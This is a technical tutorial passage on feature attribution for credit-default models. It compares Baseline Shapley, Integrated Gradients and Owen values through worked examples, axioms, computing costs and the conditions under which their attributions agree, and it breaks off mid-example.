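# Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Owen values on credit data: when and why their explanations differ

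## What does a feature attribution say about a loan application?

Credit scoring uses a loan application and a credit file to estimate how likely the applicant is to fail to repay. The lender compares the estimate with a cutoff and approves or declines. Feature attribution explains one such estimate after it is made by dividing it among the fields of the application (the "features"), so that late payments get one number, income another, and so on. Lenders can use these numbers to check a model. Researchers have also proposed using them to pick the principal reasons that a US lender must give an applicant it turns down. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this use.

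There is more than one defensible way to do the division. Feng, Zhou and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo compared two well-known methods on tabular data in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022). The two methods gave identical explanations in some common situations but not in others. To see how that can happen, we need a model, an applicant, and something to compare the applicant with.

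### A default model and its scale

A default model is a function that takes one row of a table and returns a probability of default. Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset widely used in this area, has 150,000 rows and ten input columns. Three columns count payments that were 30 to 59 days, 60 to 89 days, and 90 or more days late. The others are the card balance as a share of the credit limit (utilization), monthly debt payments as a share of income, monthly income, the number of open loans and credit lines, the number of mortgages, the number of dependents, and age. The target column records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind. With incomplete rows removed, *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) reports 8,357 defaults among 120,969 borrowers, or 6.95 percent.

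Many credit models compute in log-odds and convert to a probability only at the end. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), an applicant's probability of default rises from 10 to 20 percent. Her odds of default were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so her log-odds rise by that amount. The same increase of 0.81 would take someone from 50 percent to about 69 percent, or from 1 percent to a little over 2. Because the same contribution in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, an explanation has to state its scale. The choice of scale can also affect how features rank. In *Explaining a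 Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the order of the important features over a whole set of cases differs between the log-odds and probability versions of the same explanations.

Log-odds are appealing because logistic regression, the standard statistical model in lending, is a weighted sum on that scale. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes how lenders turn this model into a classical scorecard, which is still widely used. They divide each field into ranges, fit the regression, and rescale the result into points, for example so that every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment.

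More flexible models usually rank applicants better. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) tested models on a public file of 32,581 loan applications. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 94 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for logistic regression. But with more flexible models, nobody can read a field's contribution off a list of weights, as they can with logistic regression.

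### One applicant, compared with one baseline

Take an invented lender whose model uses four fields:

log-odds of default = −2.6 + 0.5 × (late payments) + 1.0 × (utilization) − 0.1 × (monthly income in thousands of dollars) − 0.01 × (age)

The lender declines anyone whose probability of default is above 20 percent. An applicant with two late payments and a nearly full credit card has a 21 percent probability of default.

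Asking why her score is high makes sense only in comparison with the score of another record, called the baseline. The baseline might be a row of zeros, an average customer, or, as in the table, a typical approved borrower. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) use this approach for declined applications in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They choose a reference point that the model would approve, take the difference in log-odds between it and the application, and divide that difference among the fields.

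| | Baseline: typical approved borrower | Applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0 | 2 | +1.00 |
| Utilization | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| Monthly income | $6,000 | $3,000 | +0.30 |
| Age | 45 | 30 | +0.15 |
| Log-odds of default | −3.45 | −1.30 | +2.15 |
| Probability of default | 3.1% | 21.4% | |

Each number in the last column, down to the row for age, is an attribution. Here it is the field's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. The four attributions add up to 2.15, exactly the applicant's log-odds minus the baseline's. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). On a scorecard where 20 points double the odds, 2.15 is a gap of about 62 points.

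The model's log-odds for this applicant are 2.15 higher than for the baseline. The attribution of 1.00 to late payments is only the share of that gap assigned to the difference between two late payments and none. If the baseline were an approved borrower who also had two late payments, the attribution would be zero, even with the same applicant and model. Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar effect in simulated credit bureau data. When they compared one applicant with a recent serious delinquency to a broad sample of borrowers who had narrowly passed, delinquency was the largest contribution. When they used narrowly passing borrowers whose delinquency histories were closer to the applicant's, revolving credit was the largest.

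An attribution also does not establish what causes default. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attributions from causal effects, which concern what would happen if someone intervened on a field. They note that most attributions can be read causally only under assumptions that users rarely state. For example, a prior default on the applicant's file was among the leading predictors in Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression, but it ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs in their best model. They explain that the model also had the lender's internal loan grade, which already reflects credit history. An explanation that left out the prior default would be accurate about the model but could still mislead the applicant about the decision.

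### Where the division stops being obvious

The attributions so far leave no room for disagreement, because the model treats each field separately. Now suppose the lender's data show that late payments are a worse sign when a borrower's card is nearly full. The modeler adds the term 0.5 × (late payments) × (utilization) to the formula. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one field depends on the value of another. The baseline borrower has no late payments, so their score does not change. The applicant's log-odds rise to −0.40, a probability of about 40 percent, and the gap to explain grows from 2.15 to 3.05.

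One way to divide the extra 0.90 among the fields is to start from the baseline and change one field at a time to the applicant's value. But each field's share can depend on the order of the changes.

| Attribution | Late payments changed first | Utilization changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Utilization | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Monthly income | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.15 |
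| Total | 3.05 | 3.05 |

If late payments are changed first, utilization is still at a harmless 0.20, so late payments are credited with little of the interaction. If utilization is changed first, the card is already nearly full when late payments are changed, so they are credited with all of it. Both columns satisfy completeness, yet utilization is the main reason in one and late payments in the other. Completeness fixes only the total, so a method needs an additional rule to determine how that total is divided among the features.

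An interaction in a credit model can even reverse the direction of a feature's effect. Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that higher utilization raises the risk for established borrowers but lowers it over part of the utilization range for people with very young credit files and no serious delinquency.

### Why credit data raise the question sharply

The invented model has one column for late payments, but real credit tables tend to have several columns for the same underlying trait. Give Me Some Credit, for example, has three late-payment counts. Nair and colleagues consider this typical, so they simulated a credit-card dataset with two measures of debt, two of utilization, three of past-due accounts and two of credit inquiries, plus the age of the credit file.

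One declined applicant in Nair and colleagues' data had a default probability of 85.8 percent, against 1.6 percent for the reference point. Column-by-column attribution assigned 31, 17 and 29 percent of the gap in log-odds to the three past-due measures and 26 percent to the age of the credit file. On that list, a short credit history looks about as important as any one delinquency measure. When Nair and colleagues merged the related columns, past-due accounts received 76 percent and the age of the file 30 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the applicant's debt columns counted slightly in her favor. Both lists are arithmetically correct, but they differ in level of detail, and an applicant would draw rather different conclusions from them.

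Some columns are also ratios of others. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so a method that changes the balance but not the limit or utilization evaluates the model on a record that, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, no applicant could have. In Give Me Some Credit, the denominator of the debt ratio is income, which is also a separate column.

Many fields are correlated even when no exact identity links them. Late payments, credit inquiries and high utilization are all signs of financial stress, so the information they carry overlaps. In the extreme case, a table contains two copies of the same delinquency indicator. A measure that removes one column at a time would rate both as worthless, because the remaining copy still carries the information. When fields overlap, mixing one person's late payments with another's utilization can also produce combinations that rarely occur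 in the data. Nair and colleagues warn that the fitted model is unreliable for such combinations.

### Three families of method

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, measure each field's average effect on the model's output when the fields are changed from baseline to applicant in every possible order. For the invented applicant, the values are 1.55 for late payments and 1.05 for utilization. Integrated Gradients moves all the fields together along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and adds up the model's slope with respect to each field along the way. Group methods treat a set of related fields, such as the late-payment counts, as a single unit. The group Shapley value gives the unit's total, and the Owen value divides that total among its fields.

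Integrated Gradients needs a model with a well-defined slope. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this excludes tree ensembles, whose output moves in steps. With a fixed baseline, all three families satisfy completeness, so their attributions have the same total and can differ only in how they divide it among the features. Sarpong and Commey's survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and the two columns above give reasons to expect this.

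### The ways in which two explanations can differ

Attribution methods can disagree in several ways, some of which matter much more than others. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, 21 of whom had run into disagreement between methods. They counted it as disagreement when the top features differed (21 people), a feature's sign differed (19), the top features came in a different order (18), or two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score, swapped places (16). But 24 of the 25 thought the raw numbers were not comparable across methods at all.

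Their reason was that different methods produce different kinds of quantity. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model around the applicant and uses its coefficients, while Shapley values are shares of a total. This is a good reason for caution with LIME, but it doesn't apply to Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients and the Owen value when all three explain the same output against the same baseline, because their attributions then have the same unit and the same sum. Differences in size between these attributions are real, though they may be harmless.

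The two columns for the invented applicant disagree in some ways but not others. The sizes differ, with late payments at 1.20 in one and 1.90 in the other, but the signs all agree. The top two features are the same pair in reverse order, so a lender listing two reasons would name the same features from either column, but a lender giving only one reason would not. Late payments and utilization total 2.60 in both columns, so an explanation that combined them would show no disagreement. Krishna and colleagues define scores for some of these distinctions. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share, and rank agreement counts only those that also hold the same position. For the top two here, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

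Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern between LIME and SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. Those rankings are averages over 50 applicants for LIME and 100 for SHAP, so we can't tell from them how often the two methods would disagree about a single applicant.

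The sign of a feature's attribution can also vary between applicants under a single method. In the same study, the SHAP attribution to income had its more common sign for only 53 percent of applicants, and Pratama and Tseng put part of this variation down to a genuine interaction between income and loan size. Two methods disagree about sign only when they give different signs for the same applicant. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen such a disagreement, with bankruptcy counting toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

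Differences in the size of attributions often leave their order unchanged. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) applied Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients and the Owen value to an applicant from Give Me Some Credit with many late payments and a card balance just over the limit. The Owen value gave the late-payment group much more than the other two methods did, but under all three, utilization came first among the single fields and late payments came first among the groups. The order changes only when the difference between methods is large enough to close the gap between fields. The invented applicant's Shapley values are 1.55 for late payments and 1.05 for utilization. A method that shifted 0.20 from late payments to utilization would keep that order, while a shift of 0.30 would reverse it.

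## How do the three methods compute their answers?

The invented applicant's Shapley value for late payments, 1.55, is halfway between the 1.20 and 1.90 that they got under the two orders of switching. Integrated Gradients happens to give her the same attributions, because her model's only interaction is a simple product. To see the methods come apart we need a model with a sharper bend in it. Chen and colleagues use one in *Why Groups Matter* that has only three features:

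probability of default = s(−10 + 10a + 10b − 10c)

Here a is the number of late payments, b is the amount overdue and c is an external credit score, all in scaled units. The logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds into a probability. The baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the applicant is (2, 2, 2). Between the baseline and the applicant, the log-odds rise from −10 to +10, so the probability rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995. Each method divides this increase of about 1 among the three features.

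### Eight mixtures of applicant and baseline

Baseline Shapley and the Owen value both start from the model's output on every possible mixture of the applicant's record and the baseline record. In game theory terms, the features are players, and a coalition S is the set of features that take the applicant's values while the others keep the baseline's. Three features make eight coalitions, and v(S) is the model's output on the mixture that S defines.

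| Features at the applicant's values | Record (a, b, c) | Log-odds | v, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | −10 | 0 |
| a | (2, 0, 0) | +10 | 1 |
| b | (0, 2, 0) | +10 | 1 |
| c | (0, 0, 2) | −30 | 0 |
| a and b | (2, 2, 0) | +30 | 1 |
| a and c | (2, 0, 2) | −10 | 0 |
| b and c | (0, 2, 2) | −10 | 0 |
| a, b and c | (2, 2, 2) | +10 | 1 |

The rounding error is at most 0.00005. In this model, either late payments or an overdue amount makes default nearly certain. A good credit score can offset one but not both.

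The third row is another record that no applicant could have, with an overdue amount but no late payments.

### Baseline Shapley: switching features on in every order

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint gain or cost among players. If the players join one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the change in the group's value v when that player joins. The Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi named Baseline Shapley, the players are features, and each feature joins by switching from its baseline value to the applicant's.

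There are six orders for three features. The table shows the change in the probability of default as each feature switches.

| Order of switching | Late payments (a) | Amount overdue (b) | Credit score (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| b, c, a | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| c, a, b | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

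In the second row, switching late payments raises the probability from 0 to 1, switching the credit score lowers it back to 0, and switching the overdue amount raises it to 1 again. The credit score changes the probability only when it switches between the two past-due features. This happens in two of the six orders, and each time the probability falls by 1, so the credit score's Shapley value is −0.33.

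The usual formula gets the same answer by collecting all the orders in which the same features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, where n is the total number of features and k is the number in S. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Of the n! possible orders, k!(n − k − 1)! meet this condition, because the features before i can be arranged in k! ways and those after it in (n − k − 1)! ways. For the credit score, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, {a} and {b} have 1/6 each, and {a, b} has 1/3. Adding i to these coalitions changes v by 0, −1, −1 and 0 respectively, so the weighted sum is again −1/3.

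### Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes along a line

For a smooth model, the slope is how fast the output changes as one feature alone increases. The slope at the applicant's own record can be a misleading measure of that feature's importance. The worked applicant is on the flat top of the logistic curve, where the probability rises by only about 0.0005 per unit increase in late payments. Multiplying this slope by the two units between baseline and applicant would give late payments a credit of only 0.001, even though they helped raise the prediction from 0 to 1.

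Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this objection to plain gradients and proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope over the whole line from baseline to applicant:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the baseline and f is the model. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the applicant.

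In the worked case, the point at t is (2t, 2t, 2t) and its log-odds are −10 + 20t. The slope with respect to late payments is 10 × s′(−10 + 20t), where s′ is the slope of the logistic function. Late payments travel a distance of 2, so their attribution is

2 × 10 × ∫₀¹ s′(−10 + 20t) dt = s(10) − s(−10) ≈ 1

The overdue amount has the same slope and also gets an attribution of 1. The credit score's slope is the same size with the opposite sign at every point on the line, so its attribution is −1. Most of each attribution comes from a short stretch around the midpoint, where the probability climbs from 0.12 at t = 0.4 to 0.88 at t = 0.6.

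Software usually replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, which can be wrong if the points are too far apart. With five points, the worked case comes out as 0.86, 0.86 and −0.86. These add up to 0.86, but completeness requires a total of 1. Ten points are enough to get 1.00, 1.00 and −1.00. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total this way and adding points if it is off.

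Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Their 1974 book of the same name is the usual reference for the cost-sharing rule that Integrated Gradients applies to models. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by cutting every feature into many small steps, treating each step as a separate player and computing ordinary Shapley values. As the steps shrink, nearly every random order of them stays close to the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows, and for a smooth model the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

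This happens slowly in the worked case. With whole features as players, the credit score's attribution is −0.33. Cutting each feature into two steps gives the score's steps a total of −0.47, and cutting each into four gives −0.60. The total approaches −1 as the number of steps grows.

### Group Shapley and Owen values: keeping related features together

In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to games whose players have already formed unions. The unions first divide the total among themselves, then each divides its share among its members, using the Shapley value both times (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2013). For a credit model, the unions are the groups in a partition of the features. Late payments and the overdue amount both describe the applicant's arrears, so the natural partition here is {a, b} and {c}.

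The group Shapley value is the Shapley formula with groups as the players:

GS(B) = Σ h! (l − h − 1)! / l! × ( v(T ∪ B) − v(T) )

Here B is the group of interest, l is the number of groups, and T contains all the features of some h other groups. The sum runs over every T, including the empty one. With two groups there are two orders. If the past-due group switches first, the probability goes from 0 to 1, and the credit score then changes nothing. If the credit score switches first, it also changes nothing, because the probability is already close to 0, and the past-due group then takes it to 1. The past-due group therefore gets 1 and the credit score gets 0.

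The Owen value applies a second set of Shapley weights inside the group:

OWᵢ = Σ Σ ( h! (l − h − 1)! / l! ) × ( k! (g − k − 1)! / g! ) × ( v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S) )

Feature i belongs to a group of g features, and S is a set of k others from that group. The outer sum runs over every T and the inner one over every S. For late payments, all four combinations have weight 1/4:

¼(v(a) − v(none)) + ¼(v(a, b) − v(b)) + ¼(v(a, c) − v(c)) + ¼(v(a, b, c) − v(b, c)) = ¼(1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 0.5

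By the same calculation, the overdue amount gets 0.5. Averaging over only the orders that keep each group together gives the same Owen values. In the table of six orders, this removes "a, c, b" and "b, c, a", the only two in which the credit score had any effect.

| | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Amount overdue | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
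| Credit score | −0.33 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two past-due features together | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

An applicant who asked whether her credit score had helped could be told that it helped somewhat, that it offset as much risk as her late payments added, or that it made no difference, depending on the method. The model, applicant and baseline are the same in all three cases, and none of the difference comes from estimation error.

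The three methods differ here only when explaining the probability. In log-odds, this model is a weighted sum of its inputs, and all three methods give +20, +20 and −20.

### What the methods have in common

The case for these methods rests largely on axioms, which are properties that a reasonable division ought to have. Completeness is one, and linearity is another. Under linearity, if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs, so a lender that averages the scores of two models can also average their explanations. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the model never uses. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features if swapping their values never changes the model's output and the two values equal each other in the applicant's record and in the baseline.

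Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients satisfy all four axioms. The Owen value satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, but it guarantees symmetry only between features in the same group, or between whole groups that are interchangeable. For example, if a model multiplies three features a, b and c, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an applicant at (1, 1, 1), Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give each feature 1/3. With the partition {a, b} and {c}, the Owen value gives a and b 1/4 each and c 1/2. This is because c alone counts as much as the pair, which a lender who uses the Owen value has to be willing to defend.

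### Why Shapley's theorem does not pick a winner

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies his axioms in a game with finitely many players. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists the axioms as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, with efficiency worded so that it also covers dummy players. People often cite this theorem as a reason to prefer Shapley values for explaining models.

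Shapley's theorem assumes that the game is already defined. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a machine learning model is not such a game until someone decides what it means for a feature to be absent. Marginal and conditional Shapley values result from different decisions. Each version satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own game, even when it violates the corresponding property of the model.

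Even with a fixed baseline, the theorem leaves a second gap. The game in the worked case consists of the eight values of v, but the model also has outputs for intermediate inputs, such as one late payment, half the overdue amount or a middling credit score. The theorem does not specify whether a method should use those outputs. Integrated Gradients uses them, while Baseline Shapley does not. Sundararajan and Najmi note that with continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. For example, any fixed weighted average of Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients has all four properties. An average with equal weights would attribute −0.67 to the worked applicant's credit score.

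Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe attribution methods in terms of paths. The records between baseline and applicant form a box, with those two at opposite corners. Any path from baseline to applicant that never reverses a feature gives a set of attributions, since each feature gets credit for the change in output that its own movement produces. For smooth models, a method must be an average over such paths if it satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and one further condition, that no feature gets a negative attribution if the model's output never falls on any such path. Baseline Shapley averages the n! paths along the edges of the box, and Integrated Gradients uses only the diagonal. The Owen value averages the edge paths that change all the features in one group before starting another.

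Choosing among these averages requires a further axiom, and different axioms lead to different methods. The axiom that selects Baseline Shapley is demand monotonicity, which requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, raising the applicant's value of that feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients can break this rule. For example, with the same model and baseline, it attributes 2.0 to late payments for an applicant with no overdue amount, a credit score of 2 and four late payments. If she has six late payments instead, the attribution falls to 1.5, although the model's output never falls as late payments increase. Baseline Shapley attributes 1.0 to late payments in both cases.

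The proportionality axiom leads to Integrated Gradients. It requires attributions to be proportional to the applicant's feature values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. If the two inputs were counts of late payments on two kinds of account and the model used only their total, it would be odd to credit one late payment more than another just because of the column it was in.

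A lender could reasonably want both properties, but economists had already found that they conflict. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, studied linear methods that satisfy dummy. Among those that are also unaffected by a change of units, the only ones that satisfy demand monotonicity are averages over orders of switching, and the only one that satisfies a version of proportionality is the Aumann-Shapley rule. Their third method, serial cost sharing, satisfies demand monotonicity but depends on the units. That would be a serious drawback for credit data, since an explanation should not change when income is in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

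*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) relates the same choice to rationing. Shapley's approach resembles serving claimants one at a time in a random order, and the Aumann-Shapley rule is like serving everyone in proportion to their claims. I find it hard to see why either would generally be fairer for explaining a loan decision.

Researchers have also had to correct the uniqueness results for Integrated Gradients. The 2017 paper argued that it was the only path method that preserves symmetry, but later researchers found counterexamples. Critics also questioned Sundararajan and Najmi's proof based on proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give corrected versions, one of which requires both symmetry and that attributions stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. These corrections do not change the formula or its attributions, but they mean a lender should not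 rely on the original theorem to justify the method.

### What each method costs to compute

An exact Baseline Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every coalition, and each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. The ten features in Give Me Some Credit require 1,024 model evaluations, which is easily feasible, but thirty features would require more than a billion.

Integrated Gradients does not have this problem, because a single gradient calculation gives the slopes for all features at once. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct figure, although a strongly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

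The group methods need an intermediate number of evaluations. The group Shapley value needs one for every combination of whole groups. The Owen value also needs one for every coalition in which exactly one group is partly included. Chen, Chen and Ye divide the ten Give Me Some Credit features into six groups: three late-payment counts, two income measures, two loan counts, and each remaining feature on its own. With this grouping, the Owen value needs 384 evaluations.

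| | 3 features in 2 groups | 10 features in 6 groups | 30 features in 6 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, exact | 8 | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Group Shapley value, exact | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Owen value, exact | 8 | 384 | 5,824 |
| Integrated Gradients, approximate | 20–300 gradients | 20–300 gradients | 20–300 gradients |

One way to avoid the full Baseline Shapley calculation for tables with many features is to sample feature orders at random. A thousand orders of thirty features take about 30,000 model evaluations. The estimates are right on average but vary between runs, so two features with similar attributions could swap ranks when a lender repeats the calculation for the same applicant.

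Another way to compute Shapley values is to use the model's structure. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, but their survey also covers faster exact methods for particular kinds of model. For tree ensembles, Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact marginal Shapley values over a chosen set of baseline records without evaluating every coalition. If that set contains a single record, the result is Baseline Shapley. Integrated Gradients cannot be used on tree ensembles, so its speed mainly benefits lenders that use neural networks.

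## When do Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree, and what drives them apart?

In the three-feature case, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients gave different attributions for the probability but the same attributions for the log-odds, where the model is a weighted sum. They also agree on many models with curved effects and interactions, and these models can be described exactly.

### Models on which the two methods must agree

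An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curves can have any smooth shape. For example, the risk of default might fall steeply over the first few thousand dollars of monthly income and then level off. When Baseline Shapley switches income to the applicant's value, only the income curve's output changes, and it changes by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ) no matter which other features have already switched. The average over orders is therefore the same number. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope of the same curve from x′ᵢ to xᵢ, which also gives fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). The Owen value agrees too, because it averages over some of the same orders.

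Feng and colleagues state this as the first of two results. The second is that the methods also agree on products in which each feature appears only to the first power, like the invented lender's interaction, 0.5 × (late payments) × (utilization). Baseline Shapley credits the applicant's late payments with 0.55 of the interaction, the average of the 0.20 and 0.90 they get under the two orders of switching. On the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows, the interaction's slope with respect to late payments is half of utilization, so it rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.45. Its average is 0.275, and multiplying by the two late payments gives 0.55 again. The methods agree because the slope changes at a constant rate, so its average over the whole line equals the average of its values at the two ends.

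With more features the argument needs a little algebra. For the model f(x) = x₁x₂…xₙ, the slope with respect to feature j is the product of all the other features. At point t on the line, each of those others equals (1 − t)x′ᵢ + t·xᵢ. Multiplying out these n − 1 brackets gives one term for every coalition S that leaves out j. If S has k members, its term contains their applicant values, everyone else's baseline values, and the factor tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. The integral of that factor is

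∫₀¹ tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dt = k!(n − k − 1)!/n!

This is the Shapley weight of a coalition with k members. The rest of the term, multiplied by the change in feature j, is v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). So Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley are the same weighted sum.

Both methods are linear, so if they agree on each part of a model, they also agree on the sum. They therefore give the same explanation for a credit model that adds a curve for every feature to any number of simple products, including three-way and four-way ones. The Owen value can differ from both, as it did on the product of three features in the previous section.

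Feng and colleagues thought there were probably many other cases of agreement and did not try to find them all. Eleven years earlier, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had shown in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree for every applicant and baseline if and only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above one. The methods can still agree for some applicants under other models. With (x₁ + x₂)³ and a baseline of zero, for example, both methods give the two features equal shares, by symmetry, when an applicant's two values are equal.

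### How the output scale creates or removes a disagreement

Converting log-odds to a probability applies a nonlinear function to the whole sum, so each feature's effect on the probability depends on how much the other features contribute to the score. This dependence made the methods disagree in the three-feature case.

The disagreement can be much smaller for an ordinary applicant. Here are the attributions on both scales for the invented lender's first model, which has no interaction.

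| | Log-odds, both methods | Probability, Baseline Shapley | Probability, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.00 | 8.36 points | 8.53 points |
| Utilization | 0.70 | 6.00 points | 5.97 points |
| Monthly income | 0.30 | 2.65 points | 2.56 points |
| Age | 0.15 | 1.34 points | 1.28 points |
| Total (rounded) | 2.15 | 18.34 points | 18.34 points |

The largest difference is less than a fifth of a percentage point, because the logistic curve bends only gently as her probability rises from 3 to 21 percent. In the three-feature case, the mixtures have log-odds from −30 to +30, so some fall on the flat parts of the curve, where a further change in a feature barely changes the probability.

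The Integrated Gradients column is the log-odds column multiplied by a constant, because converting to probability multiplies all the slopes by the same factor at each point on the line. Baseline Shapley changes the proportions but keeps the order, because if one feature adds more to the log-odds than another, switching it gives at least as high a probability from any starting mixture of baseline and actual values. A lender that explains a logistic regression by listing the largest positive contributions will therefore get the same list from either method on either scale. The lists can differ if the log-odds themselves contain interactions.

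If a model adds up contributions directly in probability, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on the probability scale, but converting the model's output to log-odds can make them disagree.

Some lenders need a third scale, which is an applicant's rank among all applicants. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), writing about US loan underwriting in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, point out that a lender wanting to approve a fixed share of applications cares about this rank, so it passes the raw score through another curve that turns scores into ranks. They showed that this conversion can change an explanation by explaining a neural network before and after it, using data on forest cover, not credit. The top four features kept their places, but vertical distance to water moved from ninth to fifth.

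### What happens between the corners

Baseline Shapley evaluates the model only at the corners of the box between the baseline and the applicant, while Integrated Gradients uses the model only along the diagonal between them. A theorem by Guillermo Owen connects the two methods. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) dates the theorem to 1972.

Owen's construction fills the inside of the box by blending the corners:

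m(t₁, …, tₙ) = Σ v(S) × (product of tᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − tᵢ for i not in S)

The sum runs over all coalitions. Each tᵢ is a number from 0 to 1 and can be read as the probability that feature i takes the applicant's value. Halfway along the diagonal, every probability is one half, so m is the simple average of the values at all the corners. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the slope of m with respect to tᵢ, at a point where all the probabilities equal t, is feature i's expected marginal contribution when each other feature has joined with probability t. By Owen's theorem, integrating this slope along the diagonal gives feature i's Shapley value.

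The theorem also follows from the result on products. The blend m matches the model at every corner, so it has the same Baseline Shapley attributions. It is also multilinear, so Integrated Gradients applied to m gives those attributions too. Baseline Shapley is therefore Integrated Gradients applied to a simplified model that interpolates between the original's outputs at the corners. By linearity, the difference between the two methods is Integrated Gradients applied to the original model minus its blend, a function that equals zero at every corner.

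For example, a score might equal the larger of the utilizations on two credit cards, measured in some convenient unit. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the applicant is (3, 2), the scores at the corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2) are 0, 3, 2 and 3.

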